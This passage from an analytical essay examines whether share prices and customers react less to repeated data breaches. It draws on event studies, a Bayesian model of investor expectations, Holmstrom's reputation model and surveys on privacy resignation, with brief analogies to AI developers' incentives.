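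| Attacks compared | Average CAR (number of attacks) | Rough p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First-time / recurring | −0.79% (192) / −0.14% (584) | 0.07 |
| Widely reported attacks on smaller / larger companies | −0.79% (261) / −0.06% (286) | 0.02 |
| Wide / limited news coverage | −0.41% (547) / −0.05% (229) | 0.24 |
| More severe / less severe | −0.23% (18) / −0.30% (758) | 0.88 |

The gap between first-time and recurring attacks is about as convincing as the one Schatz and Bashroush found, but it depends on the event window. On the day of the news alone, the averages were −0.25% and −0.12%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

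The two results are more persuasive together than either is alone, because they point in the same direction and their samples overlap very little in time. If they are independent, combining the p-values gives about 0.01, so luck is unlikely to explain both. However, researchers who found no gap may have been less likely to publish.

Company size is a more serious problem. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, a university summary of research by Jin Peng and colleagues, reports that large companies are more likely to have repeated breaches. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, larger companies' shares also fell less. Repeated breaches may therefore look harmless because they tend to happen to large companies, whose shares would have fallen little after a first breach too.

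In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's regressions, the share-price reaction was about 0.3 percentage points weaker for each doubling of a company's market value. If the companies with recurring attacks were typically four times as large as those with first-time attacks, size alone would explain nearly all of the 0.65-point gap. A fourfold difference is quite possible, since the companies in the sample were worth from $120 million to more than $2 trillion, but the researchers did not compare the sizes of the two groups.

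A company may also have changed since its last breach. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali point out that Equifax's chief executive and other senior managers resigned after a breach exposed the data of 143 million people. They think such changes reassure investors that the company is dealing with the problem, so the next attack does less damage to its share price. Investors may also have expected another breach and already been paying less for the shares.

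Researchers would need many more cases to find out how much of the gap is due to repetition. Suppose the true reaction is −0.8% to a first breach and −0.4% to a later one, and that CARs vary as much as they did in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample. A study would need about 1,400 breaches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to follow the same companies and compare their later breaches with other companies' first breaches in the same year, to separate weakening reactions to one company's breaches from weakening reactions across the market.

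If the gap is real, the immediate effect on share prices would give companies the least reason to improve security just after a breach has shown they are vulnerable. At a company worth $10 billion, a first attack would cost shareholders $79 million and a later one $14 million. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 5% would be worth up to $4 million a year before the first attack, but only $0.7 million afterwards.

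### Companies with strong privacy policies lose more

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also examined whether investors react less harshly to an attack when the company had tried to protect people's data. They used a commercial rating of privacy policies to compare companies above the median with the rest, controlling for size, profitability, industry and other characteristics. Shares in the companies with stronger policies fell by about 1.5 percentage points more after an attack, a statistically significant difference.

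The paper suggests that investors felt betrayed when a company they had trusted turned out to be vulnerable, but had expected little from the others in the first place. The finding rests on the 435 attacks for which all the necessary data were available. The rating also covers a company's policies and efforts, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to break into.

If the finding is right, investors still reacted to cyber-attacks when the victim was a company they had considered safe, so they had not become numb to attacks in general.

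This also means that share price reactions can discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Suppose an attack costs a company with a weak policy 0.5% of its value and a company with a strong policy 2%. The strong policy would have to prevent more than three-quarters of attacks to reduce shareholders' expected loss. If investors treat AI developers similarly, a developer with a reputation for safety could lose more from a failure than a careless competitor would.

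### Other costs of repeated breaches

Event studies of share prices measure only part of what a breach costs. *Repeated data breaches and executive compensation* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that companies cut their chief executives' total pay after repeated breaches. A chief executive who expects a pay cut has a personal reason to prevent another breach, even if the share price hardly moves.

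*How do repeated data breaches affect firm policies?* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that companies spent more on research and development and advertising after repeated breaches. Some of the extra research may have gone into better security, which would mean the companies were still responding to the pressure. The extra advertising suggests they were worried about their reputations, though it may have been a cheaper way to repair their reputations than preventing the next breach.

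Many sources also claim that repeat breaches cost companies more than first ones. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019), a working paper hosted by the University of Arizona, gives the average financial impact as $4 million for a company's first breach and nearly $10 million for a later one. The paper credits these figures to a 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the policy institute RAND.

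Romanosky measured what companies spent on cyber incidents, not how far their share prices fell. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), the spending went on investigations, customer notification and support, credit monitoring and legal action. It came to about 0.4% of a company's annual revenue, less than companies typically lose to fraud or bad debts.

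Averages are also a poor guide to such costs. Maréchal and colleagues report that the average cost in Romanosky's data was $6 million, but the median was only $170,000. A few very large incidents could therefore account for most of the increase from $4 million to $10 million.

Company size could again explain this pattern. A large company has more customers to notify and more people who might sue it, so a breach costs it more in dollars. But that cost is a smaller share of the company's total value, so its share price falls by a smaller percentage. If large companies have most of the repeated breaches, repeated breaches will on average cost more than first breaches and cause smaller percentage falls in share price, even if each company's second breach has the same cost and the same effect on its share price as its first.

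Buckman and colleagues studied whether larger penalties prevent further breaches. They reasoned that a higher penalty makes more safeguards worth buying, and tested this on breaches from 2005 to 2016, using differences between US states' laws on what companies must do after a breach. For example, some states let the people affected sue the company, while others excuse companies from notifying anyone if they can show that harm is unlikely.

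Stricter rules reduced companies' later breaches by up to half, depending on the rule. Buckman and colleagues argue that regulation gives companies their main incentive to prevent breaches. Share prices could hardly have been the main incentive for most of the organisations in their data, because 92% of the breaches happened at small and medium-sized businesses or at local organisations such as hospitals and schools, and few of these would have had publicly traded shares. Penalties from courts and regulators could therefore affect them even if investors had stopped paying attention to breaches.

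## Why a smaller reaction may mean the risk is already expected

Share prices respond to surprises. When a company announces a large profit that everyone had forecast, its shares may hardly move, because investors had already paid for that profit. Bad news works the same way. If investors expect a company to suffer two cyber-attacks a year, they pay less for its shares from the start, and they learn little new from each attack.

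Later breaches could therefore move share prices less than first ones even if investors care as much as ever. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that their own results reflect this, because the market had probably already allowed for the risk at companies with repeated attacks. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun (2021) cut a list of 267 attacks on US companies to 58 first announcements to measure the effect of unexpected news. The attacked companies' shares did significantly worse than those of similar companies, but only on the day after the announcement.

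### A model of what investors expect

Suppose each incident costs a company a share *c* of its value through repairs, fines and lost sales. Investors look *H* years ahead and estimate the yearly rate of incidents from the company's record. A gamma distribution, written Gamma(*a*, *b*), conveniently describes their uncertainty about that rate. Its average is *a*/*b*, and investors who start with it behave as if they had already seen *a* incidents in *b* years. If incidents occur at random but at a steady rate, then after *n* incidents in *t* years the distribution becomes Gamma(*a* + *n*, *b* + *t*), and investors expect (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *t*) incidents a year.

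The standing discount is the amount by which the company's value is already lower because investors expect future incidents. It equals the cost of one incident times the number they expect over H years:

standing discount = cH(a + n)/(b + t)

When another incident occurs, the company bears its cost, and investors also raise their estimate of the rate:

fall in price = c + cH/(b + t)

The second part shrinks as the record gets longer, because one more incident changes a ten-year average much less than a one-year average. The first part never shrinks, because even investors who know the exact rate of incidents don't know what day the next one will happen.

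The table shows a company that has two incidents a year, with c = 0.1%, H = 10 and a = b = 1:

| Years of record | Incidents so far | Incidents expected per year | Standing discount | Fall after the next incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 18 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Between the first year and the ninth, the fall in share price after an incident shrinks by two-thirds. Investors now expect more trouble than before and already pay less for the shares because of it. A researcher who looked only at the falls might wrongly conclude that investors had become indifferent to incidents.

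The discount grows here only because investors first expected one incident a year and got two. If they had first expected four, the discount would have shrunk from 4% towards 2%, but the falls after each incident would have been the same. Reactions can therefore shrink whether investors are becoming more worried or less.

Adding up the falls also overstates the total loss. In the year after the last row of the table, two incidents each lower the price by about 0.2%. But each day without an incident is mildly good news and raises the price slightly, which adds back about 0.19% over the year. The net loss is about 0.21%, nearly all of it the direct cost of the two incidents.

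### One more incident costs less

A company that prevents one incident avoids only the marginal penalty, the extra loss from that incident, and doesn't recover its standing discount. For a $10 billion company with the record in the table, the marginal penalty is $60 million after one year and $20 million after nine. So part of the habituation argument holds even if investors are perfectly alert, because repetition still weakens the reason to prevent the next incident.

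Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) proved a similar result about managers' careers. In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows how talented the manager is, and employers can't see effort, so they judge talent by past output and pay in advance for the output they expect. A manager who works harder this year will look more talented and earn more later.

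How much more depends on the weight that employers give to one year's output when they estimate talent. After t years, it is:

weight = h_ε/(h_1 + t × h_ε)

Here h_1 is how precisely employers knew the manager's talent at the start, and h_ε is how precisely a single year's output reveals it. If the two are equal, the weight is a half after one year and a tenth after nine, the same decline as 1/(b + t) in the share-price model. As the weight approaches zero, so does the manager's effort. At every stage, employers know how hard a manager in that position will work and allow for it, so they aren't fooled. Young managers work hard anyway, because one who worked less than expected would look untalented.

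*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same. We can apply them to safety by replacing talent with a company's underlying safety, effort with this year's precautions, and pay with the share price. Under this analogy, a company with a long, well-known safety record gains little from a year of extra care.

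Holmstrom also shows when the incentive lasts. If talent changes at random from year to year, old results become a poorer guide and employers never stop learning. An extra unit of effort then permanently brings the manager this share of what it is worth to the employer:

reward = β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ), where μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4)

β is how much the manager values next year's income compared with this year's. The ratio r compares the variance of the yearly changes in talent with the variance of luck. With β = 0.9, the reward is 46% if r is 0.01 and 85% if r is 1. If talent never changes, r is zero and so is the reward.

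Reputation therefore gives the strongest incentive when quality changes quickly and results reveal it clearly. The quality of AI systems can change quickly because developers often replace their models, and an old model's record is little help in judging a new one. But results may not reveal that quality clearly. For example, public incident counts for self-driving cars hardly matched the collisions that companies reported in California.

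Chief executives may also be an exception to the declining incentive. Zhang and colleagues found that boards cut these executives' pay, including non-cash incentive pay, after repeated breaches, which suggests that the boards hadn't made up their minds about them after the first.

### Why a lasting improvement can still pay

Holmstrom's managers can't change their own talent, but a company can change its underlying rate of incidents, for example by redesigning a product. The longer its bad record, the more it can gain from a lasting improvement that investors believe in. If the $10 billion company permanently halves its rate and investors can verify this at once, its standing discount also halves. That adds $75 million to its value if it acts after one year and $95 million after nine. Over the same period, the value of preventing a single incident falls from $60 million to $20 million.

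Investors who can't verify the improvement have to infer it from the record, which takes much longer. If the company halves its rate after nine years, investors a year later will expect 1.82 incidents a year instead of 1.91, which adds only $9 million to the value of the shares. Ten years after the improvement, that gain is $50 million, and the company has also saved $100 million in direct costs. An outside audit that investors trusted would deliver much of the benefit sooner.

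Some evidence suggests that investors notice better security. Maréchal and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jensen and Paine of municipalities that suffered ransomware attacks. The yields on their bonds, which reflect what they pay to borrow, did not change within 30 days of an attack. Over the next two years, yields gradually fell while IT spending rose, and Jensen and Paine attribute the fall to lower cyber risk. In 2010, Gordon, Loeb and Sohail compared 1,641 companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security with 19,266 that did not, and found that disclosure was associated with a higher company value. But companies with good security have more to gain from disclosing it, and they may also be better run in other ways.

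All these sums depend on c, which includes only shareholders' losses. If an incident's victims lose ten times as much as the company does, investors can predict incidents perfectly and still give the company far too little reason to prevent them.

### Do investors allow for cyber risk between attacks?

Investors who expected cyber-attacks would pay less for a vulnerable company than for a secure one, even when no attack had happened recently, while investors who had stopped caring about attacks would pay the same for both. Researchers can therefore look for this price difference in the periods between attacks.

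Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, estimated the cyber risk of 5,534 US companies from 2007 to 2018 using annual reports, in which most listed companies have to describe their main risks. They looked at what companies that suffered major cyber-attacks had written about cyber risk beforehand, then scored every other company by how closely its wording matched. A score one standard deviation higher predicted a 93% higher probability of a later attack.

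Every quarter, Florackis and colleagues sorted the companies' shares into three groups. They put companies that had disclosed no cyber risk in the lowest group and split the rest at the median score. From March 2008 to March 2019, the highest group earned 0.84% a month more than a risk-free investment, and the lowest group earned 0.17% more. The gap comes to as much as 8.3% a year. The researchers interpret it as the extra return investors demand for holding shares in vulnerable companies. Investors can get that extra return only by paying less for the shares.

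If that is right, the vulnerable companies' shares should do badly when people worry about hackers. They fell behind other shares on days with unusually many Google searches about hackers and data breaches. In December 2020, the software company SolarWinds disclosed an attack that had reached many of its customers. Over three days, the most exposed companies' shares lost 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, although most of these companies were not known customers of SolarWinds.

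However, fear of hackers alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 8.3% a year. A simple formula values a share at its yearly payout divided by the difference between the required return and the payout's growth rate. If that difference is normally 5%, adding 8.3 percentage points to the required return would cut the share's value by 62%. Part of the gap is probably luck, since the exposed companies tended to be large, profitable and dependent on information technology, and such companies did well in those years. Florackis and colleagues found that the gap remained after allowing for these characteristics and for strong industry performance, but eleven years is a short time for measuring average returns.

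An extra return also differs from the standing discount in the model. The discount covers expected losses, so shareholders pay less at the start, lose the difference as incidents occur, and end up with an ordinary return. An extra return compensates them further for uncertainty, especially the chance that many companies will be attacked at once. The study therefore shows that investors probably had cyber risk in mind between attacks, but not how large a discount they applied for expected losses.

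In *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023) mainly examined whether exposure to cyber risk matters apart from actual attacks. They counted cyber-related terms in 348,393 transcripts of executives' quarterly earnings calls with analysts, covering about 13,000 companies between 2002 and 2021. Companies that discussed cyber risk later had lower profits, cash flow and market value.

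Investors also paid more to protect themselves against falls in these companies' shares. They can buy this protection through options, and option prices reflect how much investors expect a share to move, which is called implied volatility. Jamilov and colleagues found that implied volatility was higher by 3% of a standard deviation for companies with some cyber exposure than for companies with none. Protection against extreme falls also cost more, by 1.6% of a standard deviation. These effects are small but similar in size to those other researchers have found for political risk. Some of them may come from attacks that had already happened, because executives and analysts talk about cyber risk much more after an attack, as they did at Equifax in 2017.

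The two studies make it likely that investors allow for cyber risk between attacks. They don't show that a company's discount grows as investors' reactions to attacks on it shrink. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same companies through several attacks and track their valuations or option prices between attacks. If the reactions shrank but the discount didn't grow, investors either came to care less or were too pessimistic at first.

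### Disclosure laws can shrink the average reaction

The average reaction can also fall because researchers' samples have changed. Suppose ten serious breaches become public each year, and each lowers a company's share price by 1%. A new law then makes thirty minor breaches public as well, each of which lowers it by 0.1%. The average reaction drops from 1% to about 0.3%, even though investors react to each kind of breach as before.

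Disclosure rules changed during the period that most breach studies cover. In October 2011 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, issued guidance telling listed companies to inform investors about serious cyber risks and incidents. Florackis and colleagues report that the share of companies discussing cyber risk in their annual reports rose from 39% in 2010 to more than 66% in 2012 and about 90% in 2018. Tosun notes that since May 2018, organisations in the European Union have had to report data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours.

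A stricter threshold for including incidents has the opposite effect. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 incidents that companies reported under an SEC rule for "material" incidents, those important enough to matter to investors. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07% over seven days. That is about ten times the average three-day fall that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found for attacks reported in the news, 98% of which were in the lowest severity category. The studies differ in other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from which incidents each one included.

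Changes in disclosure rules could make repeated attacks look milder than first ones. A company's second attack comes after its first, so it is more likely to fall under rules that reveal minor incidents. Researchers could check this by comparing first and later attacks of similar severity under the same rules.

### When a whole industry shares the discount

Investors may judge an industry as a whole because they can't tell its safer companies from the others. Suppose ten companies of equal size each have two incidents a year, and investors assume that all ten have the same underlying rate. If they start with the same beliefs as before, they discount every company by 1.9% after seeing 20 incidents in the first year.

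The next incident directly costs the company responsible 0.1% of its value and raises all ten companies' discounts by 0.09 percentage points. That company loses 0.19% in total, compared with 0.6% if investors had judged it on its own record. Its nine competitors together lose more than four times as much as it does. Each company therefore has little reason to be careful, even though investors are very worried about the industry. A company that permanently halves its incident rate lowers the industry average by only 5%, and nine-tenths of the resulting gain in share value goes to its competitors.

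Investors seem to place some of the blame on other companies. Jamilov and colleagues found that cyber risk at some companies affected unexposed companies in the same country and industry. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Islam and others showing that uncertainty and trading increased for the rivals of attacked companies.

But investors don't treat all companies in an industry alike. Florackis and colleagues found that no particular industry accounted for the gap in returns between exposed and unexposed companies. Tosun found that Google searches rose for attacked companies but not for comparable ones. Investors probably give some credit to a company with a better record than its competitors, though less than they would if they could measure its safety directly.

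### Can more incidents make up for weaker reactions?

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's averages, 0.79% for a first attack and 0.14% for a repeated one, give a rough idea of how frequency and decline balance out. A repeat costs about 18% as much as a first attack, so one first attack and nine repeats cost a company:

0.79% + 9 × 0.14% = 2.05%

So ten attacks cost about 2.6 times as much as one, rather than the ten times they would cost if each had the effect of a first attack. Even 2.05% may be too high, because it leaves out any recovery in the share price during quiet periods.

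If a company's attacks are all repeats, its yearly loss exceeds 0.79% only if it suffers at least six attacks a year. More generally, if reactions fall to 18% of their original strength, incidents must become about 5.6 times as frequent to keep the yearly total the same. The AI Incident Database's count grew 55% from 2024 to 2025, and at that rate such an increase would take about four years.

The model can reproduce the drop from 0.79% to 0.14%, but this isn't strong evidence that investors were updating rationally. Nobody observes b directly, so the model could fit almost any decline. With H = 10 and b = 1, investors would need to have watched the company for about nine and a half years. If they had started with much less confidence in their estimate (b = 0.25), sixteen months would be enough.

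The estimate for repeated attacks is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Its t-value is −0.98, and its 95% range runs from a fall of 0.42% to a rise of 0.14%. Nine repeated attacks could therefore cost a company nearly 4% of its value, or nothing.

If the true figure for later attacks is zero, shareholders lose 0.79% whether a company suffers ten attacks or a hundred, so no increase in frequency could make up for the weaker reaction. The immediate effect on the share price would give a company a reason to prevent its first attack but not later ones.

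Rational updating alone could not explain a reaction of exactly zero, because in the model every incident still lowers the price by its direct cost, c. A zero reaction would mean either that investors were ignoring a real loss or that the typical repeated attack cost shareholders almost nothing. The second is quite plausible, since the median cost Romanosky found, $170,000, is less than 0.002% of the value of a $10 billion company.

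## Resignation: people who object and keep using the product

Gordon and colleagues suggested that breaches may have become less costly after 2001 because customers had become less likely to leave. Customers who stay may still object to breaches but be resigned to them because they see no way to change anything.

Suppose four people keep using a messaging app after it leaks their messages for the third time. Anna never minded the leaks, so she is indifferent. Ben minds a little but thinks a free app is worth it, so he consents. Carla was furious about the first leak and barely noticed the third, so she has habituated. Dev is as furious as he was the first time, but he is resigned to the leaks because all his friends use the app and he expects its competitors to leak too.

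All four look the same in the company's user figures. But if a secure competitor let people bring their contacts along, Dev would leave at once. If a politician proposed heavy fines for leaks, Dev would probably support them and Anna wouldn't care. So a company with a million users like Dev is in more danger than one with a million users like Anna, even if both have the same sales.

### How common is resignation?

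Marketers often claim that Americans willingly exchange their personal data for discounts and free services. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) tested this claim in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* with a telephone survey of 1,506 adult internet users in the United States. Interviewers read out several statements in random order. The researchers counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted "control over what marketers can learn about me online" and that "I've come to accept that I have little control" over this information. Of the respondents, 84% agreed with the first statement, 65% with the second and 58% with both.

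The 58% figure probably overstates how many people strongly object. People who agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them would all count as resigned, as would people who would somewhat like more control but rarely think about it. The figure falls to 41% when it includes only resigned people who also rejected the idea that what companies know about them can't hurt them.

Even so, few people thought the exchange was fair. 91% disagreed that a discount entitles a company to collect information about them without their knowledge, and 71% disagreed that free Wi-Fi entitles a shop to monitor what they do online. Only 4% accepted all three exchanges the interviewers described.

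Ignorance doesn't explain resignation either. Turow and colleagues asked people 13 true-or-false questions about how companies may use personal data, and those who got more right were more likely to be resigned.

The researchers then tried to show that resignation explains why people give up their data. Interviewers asked people whether they would let their usual supermarket record everything they bought in return for discounts, and 43% said yes. Of those, 57% were resigned, while only 32% believed in such exchanges, even under a generous definition. Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up their data are more likely to do so out of resignation than after weighing costs and benefits.

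But resigned people were no more common among those who accepted the discount than in the whole sample, where they made up 58%. Resignation had almost no correlation (−0.01) with accepting various versions of the deal, while belief in such exchanges had a correlation of 0.56. The survey therefore shows that many people feel powerless, but not that this makes them hand over data. Feeling powerless may have that effect where refusing is harder than turning down a supermarket discount.

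### Do companies encourage resignation?

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that companies' routine practices encourage it. Privacy policies are a plausible example. Turow and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that reading every policy a person came across would take 25 days a year. The name is also misleading, since 58% of the people they surveyed wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy won't share their information without permission.

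These practices clearly benefit companies, but it is harder to show that they cause resignation. The survey found that the least confused people were the most resigned, which is the opposite of what we would expect if confusing policies were the main cause. Perhaps people become resigned when they understand the policies well enough to see that they have no real choice. Researchers could test this by giving some users a simple way to refuse data collection and checking whether they feel less powerless a few months later.

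Choi and colleagues (2018) described a related concept, privacy fatigue, which combines powerlessness with emotional exhaustion and cynicism. Privacy cynicism, a term from Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), combines powerlessness with mistrust of the companies that hold the data.

Resigned, exhausted and cynical people may respond differently when someone offers a remedy. A resigned person will probably accept one that is easy and works. An exhausted person may not bother, and a cynical person may suspect a trick. In a RAND survey, *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), people explained why they had turned down free credit monitoring after a breach. One wrote "Basic Apathy" and another "I did not trust the company anymore". If AI companies offered better safety settings after a failure, some users would probably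 ignore them for similar reasons.

### What people say they do after a breach

Ablon and colleagues surveyed 2,038 American adults in May and June 2015. Of these, 998 remembered a company telling them at some point that their data had been stolen or exposed. The researchers asked what they had done after the most recent case:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped dealing with the company | 11% |
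| Gave it less business | 23% |
| Gave it the same amount of business | 65% |
| Gave it more business | 1% |

Before a breach, more people say they would leave. In a 2016 survey by the consultancy KPMG, which RetailWire reported, 19% of consumers said they would stop shopping at a retailer if hackers had stolen their data there. SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds* cites another consultancy, Javelin, as finding that 33% of people would shop elsewhere. These surveys asked different people about different situations, so the gap between 11% and 33% doesn't precisely measure how many fail to follow through.

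Ablon and colleagues think that losing 11% of affected customers gives companies little incentive to improve their security. But permanently losing that many would seriously hurt most businesses, and another 23% cut back. If that 23% cut their spending by a third, and all affected customers had spent the same amount before, the company would lose about 19% of affected customers' spending.

People may not accurately remember what they did, however. In the same survey, 62% of those offered credit monitoring or similar help said they had accepted it, but an official at Experian, which sells such services, had said that acceptance was often below 10%. The two figures may cover different offers, but people probably also tend to remember acting sensibly when they didn't.

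The survey also gives a reason to doubt that most customers who stayed were resigned. Ablon and colleagues found that 77% were highly satisfied with the company's response, and about a third said the breach had cost them nothing, even counting the inconvenience. Resigned customers should have been less content, though people can be satisfied with an apology and still object to the carelessness behind the breach.

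### What people actually do

Sales and usage records are more reliable than memory, but sales also change for reasons unrelated to a breach, so researchers need to estimate what customers would have done without one. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) compared a retailer's customers whose data was exposed with those whose data was not. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compared digital payments with cash payments after a breach at an Indian food delivery platform.

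*When the Data Are Out* (Turjeman and Feinberg, 2024) studied a matchmaking website for people seeking affairs. Everyone on the site heard about its breach at the same time, so there were no unaffected users to compare them with. The researchers instead compared each group of users with people who had joined earlier, looking at how both groups behaved at the same stage of membership. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) examined revenue after a breach in the hospitality industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records.

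| Study | Change after the breach | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Janakiraman and colleagues | Affected customers spent less and moved to the retailer's unaffected sales channels | The fall in spending faded over time |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Digital payments fell 9% relative to cash | Gone three months later |
| Turjeman and Feinberg | Users searched and messaged less, and deleted more photos | Signs of a return to normal by the third week |
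| Molitor | Revenue fell | About two months |

A temporary fall costs a company little. If the 9% gap in India closed steadily over three months, it added up to about 1.1% of a year's digital payments. A business that takes $100 million a year in digital payments would miss about $1.1 million of them. Its loss would be smaller than that because some customers paid in cash instead.

The changes also show that people protected themselves when it took little effort. Shoppers moved to a channel that hackers hadn't reached, diners paid in cash, and people on the affairs website deleted photos that could identify them, so they cared at least somewhat. When the changes faded, users may have stopped being angry or just grown tired of the extra effort, and spending records aren't enough to tell which.

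Most of these studies also follow customers through only one breach. *Customer Privacy Journey*, a marketing working paper, criticizes privacy research in general for the same limitation. A reaction that fades within three months of a breach shows how quickly people recover. Habituation would mean that they react less to the next breach, which a study of a single breach can't measure.

### When a competitor is nearby

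If customers stay only because they have nowhere else to go, they should leave more often when a competitor is nearby. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing card details from its tills for months. Home Depot estimated they had taken 56 million card numbers.

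The researchers obtained a large bank's records of debit card payments at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that did not. Angry customers of the stores near a Lowe's could switch with a few minutes' extra driving. After the news came out, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in sales or visits.

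The sales figures are too imprecise to prove much, since they are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 19% rise at the stores near a Lowe's, relative to the other stores. The figures for visits are more precise, with a range from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%. If 11% of customers had left the stores near a Lowe's and none had left the others, the researchers would have noticed.

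The result counts against the idea that Home Depot's customers were desperate to leave but had nowhere else to shop. They may still have had nowhere safer to shop, since criminals had also stolen card data from Target less than a year before, and customers had little reason to think that Lowe's had better security. Switching could even increase their risk because, as Ablon and colleagues point out, people who switch have to give their personal information to another company, usually without any way to compare the two companies' security.

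### Facebook users who felt betrayed and stayed

To tell resignation from indifference, researchers need to measure people's feelings as well as their behaviour. Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, a study of a scandal at Facebook. In 2015, about 270,000 people logged in to a personality quiz on the site. The quiz also collected data about their Facebook friends, and the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the results for political advertising.

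When the press reported this in 2018, Facebook created a page where users could check whether the quiz had collected their data. Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 American users shortly before and after the page appeared. Feelings of betrayal rose among the 104 who learned that they were victims, relative to the other respondents. On a seven-point scale, the relative increase was 0.58 points for the sense that Facebook had broken its side of the bargain and 0.41 for feelings such as anger. The victims' intention to keep using Facebook fell by only 0.24 points relative to the others.

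The researchers surveyed 183 of these people again six months later and found no clear differences between victims and non-victims. But the two groups would also look alike if everyone still resented or distrusted Facebook.

Schlackl and colleagues also checked whether people who had been through other breaches reacted less to this one. They report that these people felt at least as betrayed as first-time victims, but that only first-time victims became less willing to keep using Facebook. This is what we would expect from resignation, where people still object to breaches but no longer consider leaving.

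The paper is inconsistent about which group is which. In the text, 207 people had been through an earlier breach and 173 had not, but the results table reverses these numbers. If the table's labels are wrong, people with earlier breaches reacted a little less strongly and were more inclined to leave. Chance could explain the differences between the groups whichever labels are right. Both groups felt that Facebook had failed to meet its obligations to them, so earlier breaches hadn't made people completely numb.

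In a separate experiment, 653 people imagined using SocialNet, a fictional social network that had just suffered a breach. The researchers told some of them that most of their friends were only on SocialNet and that they had posted a lot there, so leaving would be hard. These people were much more willing to stay (by 1.21 points) than those who could leave easily. They also reported more inner conflict, both at first and when surveyed again three or ten days later.

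The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difficulty of leaving must have caused the difference. An imaginary social network is a poor substitute for a real one, but the experiment shows that people may stay even when they are uneasy about it. Between the two surveys, anger faded among people who could leave easily but not among those who couldn't, so by the end the two groups were about equally angry.

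*Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (Sabherwal, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that customers alone may fail to discipline careless companies and that regulation may be needed. The evidence supports the first point whether customers are locked in or get over their anger. Why they stay matters more for regulation, because only people who still object are likely to demand it.

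### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways people can respond to a declining product or institution. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and demand change (voice). Exit directly reduces a company's sales, while voice works through complaints, lawsuits, votes and new laws.

Resigned users see no better option, so companies have much less reason to fear losing them, but these users can still push for change. Someone who stays on a social network to keep in touch with friends can tell a pollster that the company deserves a fine, or vote for a politician who promises one. Hirschman warned that when leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality leave first, and the company loses its most persistent critics. When those customers can't leave, they may complain more.

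The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows that user numbers can be a poor guide to the political and legal pressure on a company. It is unclear whether many people left Facebook. Market researchers estimated that it lost 15 million American users, while the company claimed that its user numbers kept growing. But parliaments and criminal investigators looked into the company, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion, or about $57 for each of the 87 million people whose data a quiz had collected. A developer that kept its users after a scandal could be badly mistaken if it concluded that it had avoided serious consequences.

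Some evidence suggests that people who keep handing over their data still want stricter laws. In a 2015 survey by the consultancy Bain, which Turow and colleagues cite, two-thirds of more than 900 consumers thought it should be illegal for companies to collect or use their data without prior consent. But the survey did not separate resigned people from others, and agreeing that something should be illegal takes much less effort than campaigning for a law.

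People who feel resigned about companies can also come to feel resigned about governments. Turow and colleagues described people who doubted that they could change either business or government policy. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation in policymaking* (2024) extends the concept from users to policymaking and connects weak American regulation with the flow of personal data to China. Voters who think politicians are as powerless as themselves have little reason to demand anything from them.

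Mistaken beliefs about the law can also weaken public pressure, because people have little reason to campaign for a protection they think they already have. In the telephone survey, 56% of respondents wrongly thought that a pharmacy needs their permission before selling information about the non-prescription drugs they buy.

Resignation makes the pressure on companies less steady. Losing customers reduces revenue within weeks, whereas a law or a fine can take years and may never come. Facebook's fine came in 2019, about four years after the company learned of the data collection and banned the quiz. A manager who expects to change jobs before a fine comes may not worry about it.

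### Does staying show that people don't mind?

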